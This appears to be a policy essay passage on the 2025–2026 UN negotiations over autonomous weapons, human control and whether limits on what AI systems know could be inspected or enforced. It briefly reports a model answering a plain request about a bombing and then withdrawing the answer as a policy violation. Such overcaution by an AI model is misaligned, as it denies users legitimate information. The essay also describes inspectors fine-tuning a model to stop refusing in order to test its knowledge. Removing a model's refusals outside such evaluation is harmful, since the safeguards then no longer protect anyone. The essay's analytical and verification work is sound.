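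Such a model would need to know more about violence than ordinary models do, or at least describe it more plainly, so information isolation would make it impossible. Existing safety filters can also block plain descriptions. Salvaggio asked one model to describe, without euphemism, what happens when bombs hit a school full of children. It answered, then immediately withdrew the answer for violating usage policies. Other models responded with dehumanising gore, which was no better.

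Salvaggio considers pacifist AI "almost completely implausible" because companies and governments have little reason to build it. This is surely true of the Pentagon, which has just excluded a supplier over two restrictions. But a hospital, newspaper or parliament might want such a model, and a legislator voting on a war could learn something from one that does not use the term "collateral damage".

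The idea that plain language would restrain anyone is still a guess. The German policemen at Józefów and the drone pilots over Kherson could see their victims, yet most of the policemen and at least some of the pilots kept killing. An army could easily test the effect of wording in an exercise. Half of the officers would read a summary saying that a strike would "produce limited incidental effects", and the other half would read that it would probably kill a family of five in the flat upstairs. If both groups approved the strike equally often, the wording would matter less than Salvaggio thinks.

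## Human control and information limits in the autonomous weapons negotiations

When one company refuses military work, a government can hire another, but a treaty could bind the government itself. States have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014, and human control is central to the texts they have produced. Information isolation is almost absent from those texts, although two provisions that states did not agree on would have come close to it.

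### Consensus and the two tiers

The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if none of them formally objects. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft, which would be a narrow majority if the parties voted.

A mandate to negotiate would not remove the obstacle. *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (Opinio Juris, 2026) explains that states that oppose binding rules can agree to negotiate them and then block the finished protocol. Meanwhile, they can keep using autonomous weapons that a protocol might restrict.

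Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate one somewhere else. Opponents of landmines and cluster munitions won treaties this way in 1997 and 2008, though the United States, Russia and China have not joined them. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Singapore argued that binding rules would hardly be effective without the states most able to build autonomous weapons. That is a serious objection, but most countries have given up landmines under the 1997 treaty, which the largest military powers rejected.

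Most supporters of new rules favour a "two-tier approach", which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The December 2025 draft from the CCW GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) takes this approach. Its first tier bans inherently indiscriminate weapons and any use of a weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. Its second tier covers human control, limits on operations, testing and training.

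The draft's bans overlap with existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Most of what would be new is in the second tier.

### What governments want, and why

The United States wants to work out how existing law applies before anyone writes new law. At the preparatory meeting it asked for several more years of talks, with more sessions, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. In 2025 it had objected to human control as a legal standard. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* quotes the US warning against "a subjective approach that varies in its implementation" from state to state. Austria replied that human control is close to existing law on precautions in attack, and that new technology sometimes calls for a new concept.

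Russia sees no convincing case for any new restriction on autonomous weapons. It told the preparatory meeting that the law of war already applies to them in full and that they could make war less harmful to civilians. It accepts that human control matters but would let each state choose the form and method, which would leave outsiders no way to show that a state had too little control.

China said only that it supports developing rules within the CCW and wants a mandate that everyone can accept. It gave a fuller position in a 2022 working paper, which separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, works without any human involvement, cannot be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few generals would want a weapon they could not stop, so a ban on systems with all five features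 would restrict China very little.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama lead the campaign for a binding protocol. Austria argues that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. The United States makes much the same objection to human control as a standard. Both are probably right, because a vague new standard and unclarified existing law each leave a lot to national lawyers. New Zealand adds that a treaty would last longer than a political promise. Ireland and Brazil refused to accept another round of preliminary talks, and Panama proposed limiting any such round to five days instead of the usual ten.

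This group has wide support. In early September Brazil spoke for 47 states that wanted to start negotiations, and Algeria made a similar appeal on behalf of the CCW's African members. But India wants more time to deliberate and does not want rules that stigmatise new technology. Türkiye opposes using the GGE's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

The ICRC, which takes part as an observer, also wants a protocol. Its delegate stressed to the meeting that the GGE's old mandate was complete, to discourage anyone from renewing it.

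### The December draft and the September report

The GGE met for 30 days over three years under Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador. It formally adopted its report on Friday 4 September 2026, although AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday. In den Bosch had "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

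The table compares the December draft with the adopted report, as the chair and delegates described it when they met again the following week.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A system that "can" identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening | A system that "is capable of" doing this |
| Human element | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", exercised directly or indirectly |
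| Weapons with unpredictable effects | Ban on their use | No specific ban |
| Changes the weapon makes to its own mission | None that are significant without human intervention | Limit dropped |
| Permitted targets | "Military objects" | Restriction already gone from the July draft |
| Manufacture and transfer | States must not make or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully | Paragraph dropped |
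| Legal review after modification | States should review changes with a significant impact | Provision dropped |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Reference dropped |
| Bias | States should reduce it, including in data sets | Kept in some form |
| Responsibility | People and states cannot transfer it to machines | Kept |

The definition depends on what a system can do, so a manufacturer cannot exclude a drone from it by calling the drone's autonomous mode a backup. The group considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, but did not adopt them.

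In March, RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reported that some states were also pressing for "lethal" to cover only effects on humans, not on objects. That could have excluded a munition that targets radar trucks. Those states seem to have failed, because In den Bosch said that the definition includes any system with the stated capability.

Read literally, the new wording on the human element, "control and human judgment", requires a person to judge but lets something else exercise control. A government could therefore argue that a programmed boundary on a map controls its drone. On the day the GGE adopted its report, Human Rights Watch (2026) was still urging it to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The following week, delegates from the United States, Brazil and Norway, as well as the ICRC, all used the new wording.

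Most delegates surely did not mean that, and the ICRC welcomed the report's affirmation that control and human judgment must remain in the use of force. But Türkiye recorded its understanding that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. A munition that keeps searching for six hours after its operator loses contact could probably satisfy that reading.

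### What disappeared in the last two days

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting on 3 September, shows In den Bosch removing the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. He explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal. Armenia had wanted the text to address the risk that a buyer would divert weapons to someone else.

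Switzerland warned that day that any further deletion could jeopardize the whole package, and Belgium said that "the only way to build from here is up". Further deletions followed. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

The limit on self-modification, which would have required a person to authorise any material change to a weapon's mission or targets, was probably one of the last provisions to be removed. Türkiye was still explaining how it understood a paragraph on mission parameters on the afternoon of 4 September, but a week later Norway and France listed the limit among the missing provisions.

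States also dropped requirements that a weapon be predictable, reliable and traceable (so that investigators could reconstruct what it did and why). Brazil said every earlier version had included these requirements, but the December draft doesn't contain the words. Ireland was more precise, placing them in the draft of 5 June. In den Bosch had noted that some delegations did not regard them as agreed legal terms. During the paragraph-by-paragraph debate, Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability a weapon would have to meet, according to another United Nations transcript.

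The question was fair, since a gun that correctly identifies 99% of incoming missiles might be good enough at sea, while a drone that correctly identifies 99% of fighters in a town might not. But it could have been answered by letting the standard vary with the place and target. With the requirement deleted, commanders must still predict a weapon's effects, as the law of war demands, but states have no agreed duty to buy weapons whose effects commanders can predict.

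The need for consensus helps explain these losses. The states that most wanted a report had the most to lose if the talks collapsed, so they made concessions to states that were willing to go without one.

### The ICRC's two missing rules

The ICRC accepted the July draft as a basis for negotiation but proposed two additions. The first would ban developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by people, or whose target profile represents people. The second would restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

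The ICRC struggles to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a serious risk of unlawfully killing civilians, wounded fighters or fighters trying to surrender. It also fears that armed groups and criminals could obtain these weapons, and that police forces would adopt them. Human rights law lets police use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a machine that fires at anyone matching a profile could hardly meet that standard.

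The second rule would exclude targets such as bridges and buses, which can lose their military use while the weapon is still searching. The December draft came close to this rule by restricting weapons to "military objects", but that phrase is less exact than the ICRC's and might let an army target a bus that soldiers had borrowed.

These two rules would probably protect more people than anything else missing from the report, because they don't depend on how well an officer performs under pressure. They would also restrict armies more than general statements about judgment do. An army fighting infantry would lose a weapon it might badly want, and that is more likely to be why the report omits the rules than any difficulty in drafting them.

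### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties did not agree to negotiate a treaty at their Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November. JURIST reports that they gave the GGE 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding until the drafting is finished.

Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law is enough. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, also lists Israel as an opponent and quotes a diplomat from the other side who said the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

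The GGE's previous task was to formulate elements of an instrument, and its new one is to write the instrument. That should weaken In den Bosch's reason for removing the paragraph on manufacture and transfer, which was that its wording sounded like a treaty. Supporters can also try to restore other lost provisions, since Norway, France and the ICRC have already listed them.

The undecided legal status will make bargaining harder. A government might accept a strict limit on search areas in a voluntary guide but refuse it in a protocol, so nobody will know what accepting a clause commits them to until the end. States that dislike the result can then insist on voluntary status or weaker wording, as a few did in September. Norway and Switzerland have suggested combining binding rules with practical guidelines, which would at least let delegates settle the status of each part separately.

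### Does any provision limit what a weapon may know?

The December draft limits the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. It also provides for ways to deactivate a weapon, and for testing and training so that commanders understand what it can do. It does not limit the information a system may hold or the data its developers may use.

Under its clause on bias, the only one that mentions data sets, states should take measures to prevent and reduce unintended bias, including bias in the data. Developers usually correct a recognition system that misidentifies wheelchair users by training it on more pictures of them. The clause would therefore tend to increase the information about people built into a weapon.

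The limit on self-modification came closer to isolation. It would have stopped a weapon from significantly changing its mission through machine learning during an operation. But the weapon could still have acquired new knowledge, because the limit covered only how it used that knowledge. For example, a drone could have learned to recognise a new type of truck, as long as a person decided whether to add that truck to its targets.

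The ICRC's proposed ban on target profiles that represent people would come closest of all the proposals to isolating weapons from information about people, because a profile is information. But it would still allow weapons to recognise people. A drone that targets tanks, for example, may need to do so in order to abort an attack when a family walks past. The ban would only prohibit using a description of a person as a reason to fire.

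Before the report was adopted, Türkiye put on record its view that nothing in the text obliges a state to share source code, training data or other proprietary technology, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. This is one government's interpretation, but other governments would probably agree. Even the December draft, which encouraged the exchange of legal reviews, made allowance for national security and commercial secrets.

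Diplomats have reasonably ignored isolation, since it doesn't work for armed machines, and the systems it might suit, such as general-purpose language models, mostly fall outside the definition. An army could comply fully with the December draft while using a chatbot trained on any material to draw up lists of targets for officers to approve. A rule of non-involvement would address that, but it would have to cover software that never fires a weapon.

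### What an inspector could check

The December draft provides no inspectors. Each state would review its own weapons and investigate its own incidents. The CCW has no equivalent of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which can send inspectors to a member's factories. What inspectors could find out still matters, because a rule that outsiders can check is easier for rival armies to accept.

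The physical limits on a weapon would be the easiest to inspect. A drone that flies at 60 kilometres an hour on a 20-minute battery can travel no more than 20 kilometres, whatever its software allows, and one with a single warhead can attack only once. An inspector could measure both limits in an afternoon. Cheating would leave physical evidence, because a larger battery or another warhead adds weight and bulk.

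Limits in software are harder to trust. Two drones with the same hardware might differ only in a setting that confines one to a ten-kilometre square, and the army could change that setting the day after an inspector confirmed it. Comparing the installed program with an approved copy would help, but only if the army let the inspector examine a random selection of its drones, including some already at the front.

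The same difficulty affects the ICRC's ban on targeting people. Suppose an inspector finds that a drone's software can recognise people. It may be there to stop an attack when someone comes too close, or to find people to attack. The recognition network could be identical in both cases, and only a line of code that determines what the drone does next would differ. To tell which it is, the inspector would need access to the firing rules, which armies guard closely.

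A human decision leaves less evidence than a battery, but logs can record who approved a strike, when, what was on the screen and how often that officer rejected a target. Engineers can make the logs difficult to alter by giving each entry a code calculated from the entry before it, so that changing one entry invalidates every later code. If the army deposits the latest code with an outside body each day, it cannot secretly change the previous week's entries.

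Investigators could use such a log to identify an officer who approved forty targets at 20 seconds each. They could not tell from it whether an officer who spent six minutes on a target was paying attention or noticed the playground. They would also miss a strike that the army never logged, unless they could compare the log with craters and witness accounts. Human control can therefore be checked mostly after the attack, and usually by the attacker's own courts and parliament, because no army will show its wartime records to an enemy.

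A training corpus is easier to search than its size suggests, because an inspector could run the same kind of filter used in *Deep Ignorance*, which takes little compute. The main technical problem is verifying that the developer trained the model on the documents it hands over.

One way is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, and the inspector picks some intervals at random, retrains on the declared text and checks whether the results match the saved copies. Suppose training has 1,000 intervals and the developer secretly added forbidden material in ten. Repeating 50 intervals would use about 5% of the original computing power and have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>) of including at least one of the ten. To reach 95%, the inspector would have to repeat about 260 intervals, or roughly a quarter of the training. That is conceivable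 for a small model but extremely expensive for a large one.

Inspectors could also test the model instead of examining the corpus. They would need its weights, because a model that declines to describe a nerve agent may lack the information or may only be refusing to give it. With the weights, they could train the model to stop refusing and then test it again. Even if it failed every question, the test would show only that it lacked the information that day, since its owner could later retrain it or connect it to a database.

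An army would have good reasons to refuse all of this. Its training data could reveal which enemy vehicles its weapons recognise and which they miss, and an enemy could paint its trucks to avoid recognition. The training data would therefore be the most sensitive information to show an inspector, and for an armed weapon it would be the least useful for determining whether a person controls it.

### Who could enforce an information rule

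An information rule would have a better chance in national law than in the CCW. The simplest version would require any company that releases a powerful model to leave specified technical material, such as methods for producing nerve agents, out of its training data. A regulator could examine the training data in confidence, test the finished model and fine the company for breaches.

Parts of such a system exist. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. UNODA's programme for the September talks lists a side event that compared the act with South Korea's AI law and had "security exceptions" in its title. Such exceptions would defeat any duty to keep information out of armies' own models, but they matter less for a duty to withhold instructions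 for making weapons, which is aimed at amateurs and criminals using public models.

A second form is a condition in a purchase contract. UNODA's programme also describes research by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on how armies buy AI. During procurement, a defence ministry specifies how people will interact with a system and carries out the system's legal review. The ministry could also require the seller to list training sources, remove personal data, or prove that a translation model has no connection to targeting software.

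A buyer has far more leverage than a foreign inspector because it can refuse to pay, but no one else can enforce the contract. The Pentagon ordered its officials to demand "any lawful use" of AI models, so it is unlikely to insist on a contract that forbids some of those uses. Hospitals and civilian ministries are more promising customers for a model that must stay out of military work, although their contracts would cover only the copies they buy.

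Export controls are the third form. A government could require a licence to sell target-recognition software abroad, and refuse the licence if the target profiles include people. It could apply the same rule to labelled pictures of soldiers sold to train weapons. Customs and licensing officials already handle missile parts and encryption software, so this would require similar rules in enough exporting countries, but no new international body.

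The GGE's deleted paragraph on manufacture and transfer would have been the natural place for states to promise not to sell human target profiles. That promise would have gone further than the paragraph itself, which covered only weapons that nobody could use lawfully. If states agreed in the 2027 and 2028 talks to the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people, export officials would have a clear list of what to refuse.

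They would have much less success with general-purpose models. A licence can delay the sale of a closed model to a foreign army, but anyone can download an open one. Ordinary photographs are enough to train a program to recognise people. The rule would work best for scarce data with an obvious military use, such as recordings of a particular radar. Autonomous weapons need this kind of data to attack objects rather than people.
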